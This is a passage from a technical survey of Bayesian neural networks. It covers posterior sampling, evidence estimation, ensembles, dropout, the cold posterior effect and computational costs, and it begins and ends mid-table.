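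| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, three chains | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 76.4 |

Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging over the posterior clearly beat a single network on ordinary test images. To their surprise, it did no better than a single network on blurred or noisy images, and worse than every approximation. A closer match to the posterior therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions on unfamiliar data.

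### Did the chains cover the posterior?

If several chains have each explored the whole posterior, their pooled samples should have hardly more variance than the samples from each chain alone. Izmailov and colleagues calculated the ratio of pooled variance to within-chain variance for each predicted probability and each weight. For the predictions, the ratio was below 1.1 in about 91 percent of cases on CIFAR-10 and in 98 percent for a network that classified film reviews. For most weights it was also near 1, but for some it was very large, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space.

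This matters little for prediction if the regions contain similar functions. It matters more for the entropy, which depends on how much of weight space the posterior fills, including any part that no chain has reached. The ratios are also hard to interpret. Sommer and Rügamer call such checks uninformative when applied to weights, because many weight vectors compute the same function. They also warn that chains can score well on checks of predictions because they are misleadingly alike.

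The chains indicate that peaks in the posterior can be connected even when they look isolated. On a flat slice through three samples from one chain, each sample seemed to sit on its own peak, with no path to the others. But the chain had moved from one to the next, and HMC is very unlikely to jump between separate peaks. The connecting routes must lie outside the slice, and a Gaussian centered on one peak would miss most of the region.

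Most individual weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's, but the network could still have learned a lot. As in the earlier example with a million weights, data can fix a combination of weights while leaving each one almost as uncertain as before.

### Starting from trained networks

HMC uses much of its computation to find good weights, which ordinary training does quickly. Recent samplers therefore train several networks from different random starts and begin a chain at each trained network. The chains run in parallel, typically on batches of data and without an accept-reject test. Sommer and Rügamer argue that this test does more harm than good in large networks, since it rejects nearly every move unless the steps are tiny. They think a poor starting point or too few samples causes more error than the step size does, as long as the steps are reasonably small.

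They collect results from several recent papers on such samplers. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, sampling reached 91 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90 percent for an ensemble of trained networks, and gave the correct classes slightly higher probabilities. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, the accuracies were equal, but sampling raised the average log probability of the correct class from −0.99 to −0.77. In the largest case, the sampler covered 218 million weights of the 8-billion-weight language model Llama 3. Sampling was better than ordinary fine-tuning at detecting unfamiliar text (a score of 0.95 instead of 0.80), but its loss on English text was worse (4.40 instead of 4.20).

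These methods improve prediction, but Sommer and Rügamer admit that nobody can guarantee that the chains have converged. Starting from trained networks adds another problem for the entropy. If one region holds 90 percent of the posterior probability and another holds 10 percent, but training finds each region half the time, chains that stay where they start will give the two regions equal weight.

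### The missing integral

The entropy of the posterior is the log evidence minus the posterior average of ln p(D | w) + ln p(w). Its relative entropy with respect to the prior is the posterior average of the log likelihood minus the log evidence. Perfect samples from the posterior would make both averages easy to estimate, but not the log evidence.

Measuring the spread of the samples directly, for example by fitting a Gaussian to them, can give an entropy of minus infinity. The 720 samples from Izmailov and colleagues' three chains vary in at most 719 directions, so the fitted covariance matrix has a determinant of zero for any network with more than 719 weights.

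The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so another approach is to estimate it by drawing weights from the prior and averaging their likelihoods. But almost all of these weights would fit the data terribly. Finding the few that fit well takes roughly exp(KL) draws, where KL is the relative entropy. That is about ten draws in the one-weight example with m = 1, but a number with 435 digits if the relative entropy is 1,000 nats.

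### From prior to posterior in small steps

Thermodynamic integration avoids this by moving gradually from the prior to the posterior. It raises the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, which gives a series of distributions proportional to

p(D | w)^β p(w)

At β = 0 this is the prior and at β = 1 the posterior. Let Z(β) be the integral of this expression over all weights. Z(1) is then the evidence, and Z(0) is 1 because a proper prior integrates to one. Differentiating gives

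d ln Z(β)/dβ = average of ln p(D | w) at that β

and adding up the changes from 0 to 1 gives

ln p(D) = ∫₀¹ [average of ln p(D | w) at β] dβ

Ordinary samples are enough to estimate every average on the right. *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) describes the simplest procedure, running a separate chain for each of several values of β. *Closing the Evidence Gap* (2025) uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins the averages with straight lines and measures the area under them.

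The one-weight example shows where this can go wrong. If the observations add up to 100, the average log likelihood is 100 nats below its best possible value at β = 0, 38 nats below at β = 0.01, and 0.5 nats below at β = 1. The exact integral is 2.81 nats below the best value, so the relative entropy is 2.81 − 0.50 = 2.31 nats, the correct value. Eleven evenly spaced values of β give an estimate of 5.94 nats, even with perfect averages. Using the fifth powers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which puts most of the values near zero, gives 2.55 nats.

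Averages over real samples are also noisy. Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier (2017), in *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration*, trace much of the resulting variability to the end of the path near the prior, where the likelihood varies enormously from one draw to the next. To compare two models, they avoid the prior by following a path directly from one posterior to the other, which gives the ratio of the two evidences. We can use this ratio to find which posterior has the higher entropy, but not the entropy of either.

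Symmetry does not bias the result here, because the average log likelihood is the same in every copy of a solution. A chain that stays in one copy still gives the correct evidence for all the copies together. The result will be biased, however, if the chain misses a region where the network fits the data differently.

Annealed importance sampling uses the same series of distributions. It starts with draws from the prior, moves them through the series with a sampler, and multiplies the likelihood ratios along the way. The average of these products estimates the evidence. Nested sampling keeps a set of points from the prior and repeatedly replaces the point with the lowest likelihood with a new draw that has a higher likelihood. With 100 points, each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by about 1 percent. Reaching a posterior 5,000 nats from the prior would take around 500,000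 replacements, each harder to find than the last.

These methods are difficult to use on neural networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) makes them easier to use by starting from a quadratic bowl fitted around one trained solution instead of from the prior. The integral of the bowl has an exact formula, so sampling is needed only to estimate the effect of the difference between the bowl and the real loss. But this approach assumes that the posterior has essentially one peak, so it leaves out the solution's symmetric copies and any other solutions.

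*Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) estimates that thermodynamic integration typically takes ten times as many likelihood evaluations as sampling the posterior alone. At that rate, finding the entropy of Izmailov and colleagues' classifier would take about 600 million passes through the data.

### A list of networks

If we choose one of the M separately trained networks in a deep ensemble at random, the entropy of that choice is at most ln M, which is 3.91 nats for 50 networks. This limit depends only on the number of networks, not on how much they have learned.

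As a distribution over continuous weights, the ensemble is a set of isolated points. Its differential entropy is minus infinity and its relative entropy over the prior is infinite, as for a single network. We could make both finite by replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation s. For d weights, the entropy is then

ln M + d · (1.419 + ln s)

as long as the Gaussians don't overlap. With a million weights, halving s lowers the entropy by 693,000 nats, while the contribution of 50 networks is still 3.91. The result would depend almost entirely on the width we chose.

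### What an ensemble leaves out

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, show how an ensemble differs from a posterior. They start from the objective of variational inference, which is the average loss under a distribution Q plus λ times the relative entropy of Q with respect to the prior. The standard Bayesian choice is λ = 1. They minimize this objective by gradient descent on the whole distribution, which they represent with many individual weight vectors, rather than restricting Q to a simple family such as Gaussians.

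With λ = 0, each weight vector follows the slope of its own loss, independently of the others. This is how people train deep ensembles. Setting λ to 0 removes the relative entropy, which contains minus the entropy of Q and minus the average log prior density. Weight decay restores the prior term but not the entropy term, so nothing stops each network from settling at a single point.

Wild and colleagues prove that the share of a deep ensemble's networks that end at each minimum equals the probability that a random start lies in its basin, the region from which following the slope downhill leads to that minimum. Suppose each network has a single weight, drawn initially from N(0, 1), and the loss has minima at −1 and 2, with the boundary between their basins at 0.5. Then 69 percent of the networks end at −1, even if the minimum at 2 is much deeper and the posterior lies almost entirely around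 it. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not "a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) disagrees, showing that ensembles count as approximate Bayesian inference under certain assumptions. Izmailov and colleagues also found that an ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of mean-field variational inference, even though the latter is more clearly a Bayesian method. These views can be reconciled because an ensemble can contain many of the functions that matter for prediction and still have no meaningful entropy over its weights.

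Adding Langevin noise to every network's training restores the missing entropy term, and in the long run the networks are samples from the posterior. In practice, the noise hardly helped. On eight regression data sets, Wild and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles, noisy ensembles, and noisy ensembles whose members also repel each other. The ordinary ensemble predicted best on three data sets, the noisy ensemble on three, and the repelling ensemble on two.

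Their explanation is that a network has far more minima than any ensemble has members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima, 16 of 20 members each ended up alone in a minimum. The noise moved them around within their minima but never into another, so it added a little local width without correcting how the members were distributed among the minima.

This seems to conflict with the good results from samplers that start at trained networks and also tend to stay nearby. The likely explanation is that those samplers keep many weight vectors from each run, while Wild and colleagues keep only the last, so each minimum contributes one slightly displaced network. In a small regression test that Sommer and Rügamer report, a single chain that kept 1,000 samples predicted about as well as 35 separately trained networks.

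### Ensembles that repel each other

Noise is not the only way to restore the entropy. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, make the members push each other apart. If ρ is the density of the ensemble's members in weight space, each member moves in the direction

slope of ln posterior − slope of ln ρ

The second term is the direction in which the entropy of the ensemble rises fastest, and it moves members away from crowded regions. In the one-weight example, the pull toward m on a member at w is 100(w − m). If the ensemble is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the outward push is (w − m)/v. The two balance when v is 0.01, the posterior variance.

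A finite ensemble has no density, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate one by placing a smooth bump on each member. They prove that the ensemble reaches the posterior when the number of members grows without limit and the estimate becomes exact. If the bumps keep a fixed width, their variance counts as part of the ensemble's. With bumps of standard deviation 0.05 in our example, even an infinite ensemble would have a variance of 0.0075 instead of 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.1 or more, the ensemble would collapse to a point.

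Pushing weights apart can also fail to diversify an ensemble's predictions, because distant weight vectors may compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tested repulsion between the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. On a small regression problem with two clusters of data, this gave nearly the same uncertainty in the gap between the clusters as HMC, while ordinary ensembles and repulsion between weights gave too little. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that later methods have also applied repulsion to a network's internal features and gradients.

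The results on images were less consistent. For classifiers of clothing pictures, repulsion between outputs raised the score for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.958 to 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the same score from 0.843 to about 0.79. Repulsion between weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.6 to at most 85.9 percent.

Even if repulsion worked perfectly, it would use only the slope of the entropy, not its value. It would produce a set of posterior samples, and we would still need the evidence to calculate the entropy.

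### Dropout as a distribution over weights

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) reinterprets dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, as variational inference. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout gives the network a distribution over weights in which each unit's outgoing weights take their trained values with probability p and are all zero otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani argue that training with dropout and weight decay brings this distribution close to the posterior of a related model, a stack of Gaussian processes.

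To use the distribution, we leave dropout on after training, run the network many times on the same input, and look at the average and spread of the outputs. This requires no change to training. In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to make predictions far outside the range of the data. Standard dropout, with all units switched on, predicted an absurd value with high confidence. The repeated runs also gave an absurd value, but their spread showed that it was unreliable.

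The entropy of this distribution is easy to calculate because each unit is on or off independently. For 1,000 units, it is at most 693 nats with a dropout rate of 50 percent and at most 325 nats with a rate of 10 percent. But the person training the network usually sets the rate, and the data have no influence on it. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) warns that dropout's uncertainty is therefore effectively fixed in advance.

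In the one-weight example, if the 99 observations add up to 100, training sets the weight to 1. Dropout at a rate of 10 percent then makes w equal to 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.3. With 999,999 observations of the same average, the standard deviation under dropout would still be 0.3, although the posterior's would have shrunk from 0.1 to 0.001.

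### An infinite relative entropy

A more basic objection, from Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani's *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), is that a dropout distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of weight vectors, which has zero probability under a Gaussian prior. The relative entropy that variational inference is supposed to minimize is therefore infinite or, as Hron and colleagues put it, undefined. Multiplying all of a unit's outgoing weights by the same Gaussian random factor doesn't help, because it confines them to a line, which also has zero probability under the prior.

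Gal and Ghahramani had dealt with this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. The relative entropy is then finite, and the part that depends on the trained weights is ordinary weight decay. The rest doesn't affect training, but it grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow, so the total doesn't measure anything.

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) gives every weight its own Gaussian noise, which avoids the zero-volume problem. But it uses the log-uniform prior, because no other prior makes the relative entropy independent of the size of the trained weights. This prior is improper, and Hron and colleagues prove that the posterior usually is too.

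Cutting off the prior's extremes does not fix it, because the posterior mean then depends on where the cuts are made. Hron and colleagues consider a classifier with one weight and a single observation, an input of 1 with the label "yes". If the weight's size can range from 10⁻³ to 10³, the posterior mean is about 72. If it can range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶, the mean is about 36,000. They show that as the range widens, the mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how fast each end moves.

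The method still works in practice. They explain that when the approximation is restricted to Gaussians, the relative entropy becomes a well-behaved penalty that favors small means and large variances. Training is then a form of penalized maximum likelihood, which may predict well but doesn't approximate any posterior.

For distributions on points or lines, they propose a repair called the quasi-KL divergence. It spreads the approximation out with a little noise, calculates the relative entropy, subtracts the part that grows without limit, and lets the noise shrink to zero. Cutting the weights into ever finer cells gives the same answer for a finite set of points, namely

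Σ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w)]

where q(w) is the probability of each point and p(w) is the ordinary prior density there.

This gives the training objective a sound basis, but it doesn't restore the measurement. In the dropout version of the one-weight example, the quasi-KL divergence from the N(0, 1) prior is 1.04 nats. If we record the weight in units a thousand times larger, the prior density rises a thousandfold and the divergence falls to −5.86 nats. It depends on units, as differential entropy does, because q is a probability and p is a density, so the widths no longer cancel.

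It also no longer provides a lower bound on the log evidence. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why people who use dropout usually have to choose the prior's settings by checking predictions on held-out data rather than by maximizing the bound.

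## Why do predictions often improve when the entropy term is weakened?

Variational inference chooses a distribution over weights that minimizes the average loss minus the distribution's entropy, where the loss is the one that ordinary training with weight decay minimizes. Under Bayes' rule, the entropy term has a coefficient of 1. In practice, networks often predict better when the coefficient is much smaller, which shouldn't happen if the prior and the likelihood are right.

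### The temperature formula

The posterior at temperature T is

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T) ∝ e^(−M(w)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. M plays the part that energy plays in physics. For any distribution q over the weights,

T · KL(q ‖ p_T) = average of M under q − T · h(q) + constant

The left side is smallest when q equals p_T, so the posterior at temperature T minimizes the average energy minus T times the entropy. Lowering T gives the entropy less weight, which favors narrower distributions. As T approaches zero, only the energy matters, and the distribution shrinks to the point estimate with the lowest M.

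In a Gaussian posterior, cooling multiplies every variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged, so the entropy changes by ½ ln T per weight. A temperature of 0.01 lowers the entropy by 2.303 nats per weight, as much as the 99 observations did in the one-weight example. For a million weights, the entropy would fall by about 2.3 million nats without any new data.

Lowering the temperature T also makes each draw from the posterior fit the training data better. In a Gaussian posterior, the average of M exceeds its minimum by T/2 per weight. Suppose there are 50,000 training images and the data firmly determine 20,000 combinations of weights. At T = 1, a random draw has a training loss about 10,000 nats above the minimum, or 0.2 nats per image. At T = 0.01, the excess is about 0.002 nats per image.

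### Cooling only the likelihood

A second kind of tempering raises the likelihood to the power 1/T but leaves the prior unchanged. If the 99 observations add up to 100 and T is 0.01, both kinds give the single weight a standard deviation of about 0.01. The mean is 1 if we temper both the likelihood and the prior, and 1.01 if we temper only the likelihood, because the prior then has less influence.

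They differ much more for weights that the data leave undetermined, such as the weight attached to the sensor that never goes off in the data. Cooling both the prior and the likelihood to T = 0.01 reduces this weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, although the data contain no information about it. If the sensor then activates and the input is (1, 1), the mutual information between the label and the weights is 0.005 nats instead of 0.349, so the warning has almost disappeared. Cooling only the likelihood leaves it at 0.347.

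Aitchison (2020) points out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that, for Gaussian priors, the two kinds of cooling differ only in the prior's variance. Cooling both the likelihood and the prior to temperature T with a prior variance of 1 is the same as cooling only the likelihood with a prior variance of T.

Variational methods usually cool only the likelihood, by multiplying the relative entropy to the prior by a temperature T in the training objective. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, list papers that use values of T from 1/2 down to 0.00001.

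### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues used Langevin dynamics with momentum to sample the weights of two networks at many temperatures. One was a 20-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images, and the other classified film reviews as positive or negative.

At T = 1, the averaged predictions were correct for 88.2 percent of the test images, compared with 92.2 percent for a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. On film reviews, accuracy was 82.0 percent at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved calibration on both tasks. Wenzel and colleagues called the improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They found several earlier papers that had lowered the temperature, in one case through a programming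 mistake. They knew of no paper in which a Bayesian neural network did well at T = 1.

If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues checked this with small networks, using labels generated by a network whose weights were drawn from the prior. T = 1 was best with both their sampler and HMC. They also estimated that drawing infinitely many samples for CIFAR-10 would lower the test loss at T = 1 only from 0.358 to 0.341 nats, still higher than the loss at low temperatures. They suspected that the prior was responsible but could not establish the cause.

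### Randomly altered images

The CIFAR-10 experiment used data augmentation (random flips and shifts). Izmailov and colleagues repeated it using Wenzel and colleagues' code, with and without augmentation, and with two ways of normalizing the values inside the network. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Normalization | Augmentation | T = 1 (%) | T = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
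| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling improved predictions with augmentation and worsened them without it. Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5 percent at T = 1 on the film review task by running the same code with its default settings. That task had seemed to need another explanation because it had no augmentation. When they sampled a film review network with HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log probability.

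Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain the effect of augmentation through label noise. A regression model has a setting for the noise in its targets, but a standard classifier has no such setting for its labels. Suppose there are C classes and every set of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand. After we see one label, the expected probability of that class is 2/(C + 1), which is only 18 percent for ten classes. At temperature T it is

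(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

or 92 percent for T = 0.01. The prior on a network's weights doesn't make all class probabilities equally plausible, so these figures are only a guide. But CIFAR-10 has almost no wrong labels, and a cold posterior represents this better.

Data augmentation makes the problem worse. Ordinary training averages the log probability of the label over the altered versions of an image, so with eight versions, each counts as one eighth of an observation. By the same calculation, a label raises the expected probability for each version from 10 percent to only 11. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct the error augmentation introduces.

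The averaged log probability isn't a valid likelihood either. If a network gives one version of a photo a 0.9 probability of being a cat and another version 0.1, averaging the logarithms and converting back to probabilities gives 0.3 for "cat" and 0.3 for "not cat", which add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, 2021) averaged the probabilities instead, which gives 0.5 for each. They could calculate this likelihood exactly by using a fixed set of eight versions per image.

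Nabarro and colleagues found that the cold posterior effect persisted in all but one of their augmented models, so the invalid likelihood can't be the whole cause. The exception averaged the network's raw outputs over a fixed set of augmented versions of each input, and it predicted worst. They also argue that a model that includes augmentation is probably closer to the truth, because augmentation improves predictions. The good results at T = 1 without augmentation may therefore be the artifact, rather than the cold posterior effect.

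That is a fair objection to dismissing the effect, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the augmented model. Kapoor and colleagues found stronger evidence on this point by replacing the standard likelihood with one that explicitly models the amount of label noise. At T = 1, the new likelihood matched or beat tempering, even with augmentation.

### Labels that everyone agreed on

Aitchison also blames the likelihood, but for a different reason. The makers of image data sets often discard ambiguous pictures. Suppose S people label each picture independently, and the picture enters the data set only if they all agree. If each person says "cat" with probability p, the picture enters as a cat with probability p^S, which is the ordinary likelihood at a temperature of 1/S.

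This also answers an objection to tempered likelihoods. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 leaves them adding up to less than 1. Wenzel and colleagues noted that we could assign the missing probability to an extra outcome, but called it non-Bayesian to invent an outcome that can't occur. In Aitchison's model, the extra outcome does occur when the labelers disagree. If three labelers each say "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, they all say "cat" with probability 0.729 and all say "dog" with probability 0.001. They disagree with probability 0.27, and the picture is then thrown out.

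Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images each classified by about 50 volunteers. One data set contained the 12,500 images on which the volunteers agreed most, and another contained 12,500 random images. Cooling cut the test error to about a third on the first but by only about 20 percent on the second. Adding random errors to CIFAR-10 labels removed the cold posterior effect and eventually reversed it.

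A third test used about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Cooling helped a lot when the network was trained on one label per image, but much less when it was trained on all 50. This result is almost guaranteed, because 50 labels that mostly agree strengthen the likelihood about as much as a temperature of 1/50. Aitchison accepts this and replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels.

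Curation can't easily explain why the effect disappears without augmentation, because the CIFAR-10 labels are the same either way. The tempered likelihood also leaves out the discarded images, which Aitchison's full model includes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) concludes that curation explains only part of the effect, and Aitchison expects other causes too.

### A poor prior

Wenzel and colleagues sampled image classifiers from their prior, which gives each weight an independent N(0, 1) distribution. A typical sample assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes, which a sensible classifier would not be expected to do. The effect was stronger in deeper and wider networks, and changing the prior's variance did not remove it.

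If a poor prior were the main cause, a better prior should weaken the effect. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reports mixed results. In fully connected networks, priors that make very large weights more likely improved predictions and reduced the effect. In residual networks for images, priors that correlate neighboring weights also improved predictions, but made the effect slightly stronger. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the effect in the fully connected networks was tiny to begin with, about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on pictures of clothing.

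*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with curation alone, data augmentation alone and the prior alone, so the effect seems to have no single cause. The causes may all involve underfitting. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect can occur only if the ordinary posterior underfits, which is plausible because lowering T always improves the average fit, as measured by M.

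The effect also appears outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), Bayesian networks learned to play simple video games by trial and error, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures. Colder posteriors scored higher, even though the training used no curated labels.

### The approximation

Cooling can also compensate for errors in the approximate posterior. In the one-weight example, the batch noise in stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics raised the variance from 0.01 to 0.0163. Setting T to about 0.4 would bring the variance back to 0.01, so the nominally cold sampler would draw from the correct posterior. This probably wasn't the main reason cooling helped in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, where low temperatures were best at every batch size from 32 to 256.

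Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested the approximation most directly, in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They used three image data sets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST) and left out augmentation so that it would not confuse the results. They combined each data set with four families of priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t), which differ mainly in how readily they allow large weights. The temperature ranged from 1 down to 0.0000001, and they trained each combination three times.

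They compared seven methods of inference:

- two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON
- a linearized Laplace approximation with a diagonal curvature matrix
- two methods that use a set of networks that repel each other, one of them the repulsive ensemble, with each method applied first to the weights and then to the outputs

For a given method and data set, the four priors gave nearly the same accuracy at every temperature. The inference method mattered much more than the prior. Both mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, and even at their best temperatures they generally performed worst. The Laplace approximation also responded to temperature, but less consistently. It gave good log probabilities but poor calibration. The repelling networks often matched or beat ordinary training. Temperature hardly affected them when the repulsion acted on the weights, and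 affected them slightly when it acted on the outputs.

The data and likelihood were the same throughout, so the strong effect in mean-field methods must come largely from the approximation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cooling offsets the excessive predictive variance that Odgers and colleagues found in mean-field inference.

The weak effect among repelling networks is harder to interpret. Their approximation may be good enough that cooling is unnecessary. But a handful of networks in a space of millions of weights represents very little of the posterior's entropy, so changing the strength of the entropy term may have little effect. The HMC results on film reviews are better evidence that an accurate posterior can predict well at T = 1.

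Cheng and colleagues warn that their results don't mean that priors are unimportant. They tested only simple families of priors with fixed settings, and priors designed for a particular architecture or defined over functions might behave differently. They had a limited budget for tuning and selected training settings by validation accuracy, which may have favored accuracy over good uncertainty estimates. They also cooled the whole posterior in every experiment, so they did not test cooling the likelihood alone.

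Even an accurate posterior can benefit from cooling when the test inputs differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network on clean digits and tested it on very noisy ones. Ordinary training reached nearly 60 percent accuracy, but single networks drawn by HMC at T = 1 reached only about 20 percent. The gap closed at T = 0.001. The researchers explain that each draw at T = 1 fits the training data less well than a trained network does, and that averaging the draws' predictions makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

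### What the entropy of a cooled posterior means

One interpretation of a cooled posterior is that cooling corrects a wrong model, so the colder distribution's entropy measures our uncertainty more accurately. This is exactly right in the one-weight example if the noise in the 99 observations has variance 0.01 but the model assumes 1. The correct posterior then has an inverse variance of 99/0.01 + 1 = 9,901. Cooling only the likelihood to T = 0.01 gives 99 × 100 + 1, which is also 9,901. At T = 1, the entropy overstates our uncertainty about the weight by 2.30 nats.

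Kapoor and colleagues defend tempering on these grounds. They argue that every realistic model is somewhat wrong, so there is no reason to expect T = 1 to be best or to be alarmed when it isn't. Sommer and Rügamer similarly attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood rather than to a flaw in the posterior as a target. When we can identify the error, though, correcting the model seems better than cooling the posterior, because the entropy then follows from assumptions that others can check.

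The other reading is that T is just a setting that improves predictions. This seems right for mean-field networks, because the entropy of their weights is usually too low already and cooling lowers it further. Aitchison warns that needing heavy tempering may point to a problem with the prior or the inference, which must be fixed before the uncertainty estimates can be accurate.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature by performance on validation data. This is sensible for prediction, but it can leave the entropy almost arbitrary. If a network predicts equally well at T = 0.01 and T = 0.001, validation gives no reason to prefer either, but the entropy of a Gaussian posterior differs between them by 1.15 nats per weight, or 1.15 million nats for a million weights.

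## What does a weight posterior cost in a large network?

An ordinary network stores one number for each weight and runs once for each prediction. A posterior takes more memory, more training time and usually many more runs per prediction. Most methods save memory and computation by leaving out part of the distribution, which limits the entropy we can report.

### Memory

The image classifier ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, which take 45 megabytes at four bytes each. The full covariance matrix of a Gaussian over these weights has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, or about 500 terabytes. Storing each symmetric pair only once would halve this, but calculating the determinant for the entropy would still take about 5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A mean-field Gaussian needs only a mean and a variance for each weight, or 90 megabytes in all.

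The table compares this network with a language model of 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes per number.

| Method | 11.2 million weights | 8 billion weights | Runs per prediction | Weight entropy available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 45 MB | 16 GB | 1 | None |
| Dropout | 45 MB | 16 GB | Often 10 | Fixed by the dropout rate |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 90 MB | 32 GB | Often 10 | Finite, but ignores correlations |
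| Ensemble of 10 networks | 450 MB | 160 GB | 10 | At most 2.30 nats, for the choice of network |
| 1,000 posterior samples | 45 GB | 16 TB | 1,000 | None without the evidence |
| Full Gaussian | 500 TB | 128 million TB | One per draw | Exact if the posterior is Gaussian |

The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation is a compromise between storing the full covariance matrix and storing only its diagonal. For a standard ResNet-18, its small matrices have about 94 million entries in total, which take up 376 megabytes. The entropy computed from it still ignores correlations between layers.

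A posterior over only the last layer needs even less memory. The last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has 5,130 weights, so a full covariance matrix takes only 105 megabytes, but the entropy then covers less than 0.05 percent of the network's weights. The saving is much smaller in a language model, whose last layer has a set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 inputs, that layer has 524 million weights, and a full covariance matrix would take about 550,000 terabytes.

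### Training time

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, describe how computation grows with network size. A diagonal Laplace approximation takes one more pass through the data after training. This pass can run out of memory because it needs a separate gradient for each example in a batch. For 8 billion weights and a batch of 16 examples, those gradients would take 256 gigabytes. Mean-field variational inference multiplies the work of each training step by the number of weight vectors drawn, which is often one. Sampling with random batches takes as much computation per step as ordinary training, but it usually needs more steps so that successive samples are not too alike.

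In practice the overhead is somewhat larger. Kim timed training steps for image classifiers with 43 million and 305 million weights. Standard variational inference took 1.95 times as long per step as ordinary training on the smaller network and 1.48 times as long on the larger one. The score-based method took 2.58 and 2.13 times as long. Kim also reports that the score-based method used only 10 percent more memory than ordinary training, but this figure must be incomplete. The method keeps two Gaussians, the previous and the current, which for 305 million weights would take 4.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number. That is more than twice the reported total of 2.3 gigabytes.

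### Is sampling now as cheap as training?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling's reputation for being hopelessly slow is out of date. That reputation comes from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run by Izmailov and colleagues, which took 61 million passes through the data. Sommer and Rügamer write that when a chain starts from a trained network, sampling takes roughly as long as the training did, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. Since the training has to come first, a sampled network takes about twice as long to produce as an ordinary one.

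Their own timing comparison comes from the small regression test mentioned earlier, in which one chain matched 35 separately trained networks. Training the 35 networks took longer, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. The table gives the results for larger networks that they collected from other papers:

| Network | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million weights | Log probability of the correct class | −0.30 | −0.26 |
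| | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Log probability of the correct class | −0.99 | −0.77 |
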